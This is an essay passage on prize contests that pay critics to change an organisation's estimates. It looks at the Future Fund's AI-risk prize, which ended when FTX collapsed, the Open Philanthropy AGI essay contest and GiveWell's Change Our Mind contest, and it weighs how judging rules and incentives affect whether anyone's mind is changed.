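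A scheduled review gives people a reason to publish a new figure without seeming to have lost their nerve. The US Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its main air-quality standards every five years. The agency has often been late, and campaigners have gone to court to force it to finish. This suggests a deadline works best when an outsider can enforce it. The 1979 rules on recombinant DNA went a little further and included a procedure that allowed for their eventual elimination.

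Reviews won't help if the same people copy last year's number each time. Reviewers need to publish what evidence they considered and how much each piece changed their estimate, even when the total change is zero. Otherwise an outsider can't tell whether the estimate stayed at 20% because they weighed the evidence carefully or because nobody prepared for the meeting.

### The prize that FTX ended

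Some funders have tried paying people to prove them wrong. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy financed mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced a prize for changing its views on AI. It first published its own estimates, which were a 20% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do what people can, would exist by 2043, and a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI if it arrived by 2070.

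The fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved its estimate from 15% down to 7% or up to 35%, and as much as $1.5 million for larger moves. These terms were unusually close to a precommitted falsifier, but the fund didn't say in advance what evidence would persuade it, so contestants had to guess.

The two thresholds weren't equally far away. In odds, the fall to 7% required evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 2.3, while the rise to 35% required about 3.1 to 1. The averaging rule also implies which payment the fund should have expected to make. If the contest could only end at 7% or 35%, then:

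(71% × 7%) + (29% × 35%) ≈ 15%

The fund should therefore have expected to be about two and a half times as likely to pay for a lower estimate as for a higher one. If it had paid mostly for lower estimates, that would not have shown that the contest was biased towards them.

The fund's staff would have decided whether an essay had changed their minds, although the fund also planned smaller prizes judged by superforecasters. A staff member who had become less worried would have had to admit it and approve a large payment. But because the starting estimates were published, staff would have found it awkward to praise an essay and then say that their estimates hadn't changed.

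FTX collapsed in November, the fund's team resigned, and the contest ended before its December deadline without awarding the prizes, so nobody found out how the staff would have behaved. The prizes depended on the same donor as the rest of the fund's work. If the fund had placed the prize money with an independent trustee at the start, the contest might have survived, though a bankruptcy court could still have tried to recover the money.

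### Two contests that paid

Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, ran a similar contest in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes. It asked nearly the same two questions, about when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. But it awarded the prizes to the best essays rather than promising a fixed sum for moving its estimate by a stated amount.

All six winning essays argued for later AI or less danger. One inferred from low interest rates that financial markets didn't expect transformative AI soon, and another argued that AI was unlikely to deceive its trainers by default. The prizes are good evidence that a worried funder will pay its critics, but not that the funder became less worried. The foundation warned that its judges did not endorse every argument and had sometimes liked an essay for clearly stating a conclusion they disagreed with. It doesn't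 seem to have published the judges' estimates from before and after the contest, so outsiders can't tell whether the essays changed anyone's mind.

One argument for the looser rules is that a judge may learn a lot from an essay that moves her estimate from 15% to 12%, and the Future Fund's main prizes would have paid nothing for it. Another is that paying for quality removes the reason for judges to deny that they changed their minds. But it also lets a funder collect excellent criticism without changing what it does.

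GiveWell, which recommends charities by estimating how much good each donation does, got more from its 2022 *Change Our Mind* contest. It offered a first prize of $20,000 and chose two winners. Noah Haber argued that an organisation that picks the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to pick overestimates. Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present went through GiveWell's calculations for water treatment and suggested specific corrections.

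The contest followed a critique by the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that had pointed out that the benefits of treating children for worms might fade over time. GiveWell paid the institute $20,000 for the critique and said that accounting for this possible fading would probably reduce its estimate of the benefits by 10 to 30%.

GiveWell could accept criticism more easily because it was lowering estimates of how much good a programme does, not of how dangerous something is, and it could move donations to another charity without shrinking. It also published its spreadsheets, so a critic could change one cell and see what happened to the answer. Nobody could do that with the Future Fund's 15%, because it was mostly a judgement.

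In all three contests, the organisation that held the estimate also chose the judges. GiveWell's critics could redo the calculations if they thought it had ruled against them unfairly, but entrants to the AI contests could only disagree. Some of those entrants might also later want a grant from the people who had turned them down.
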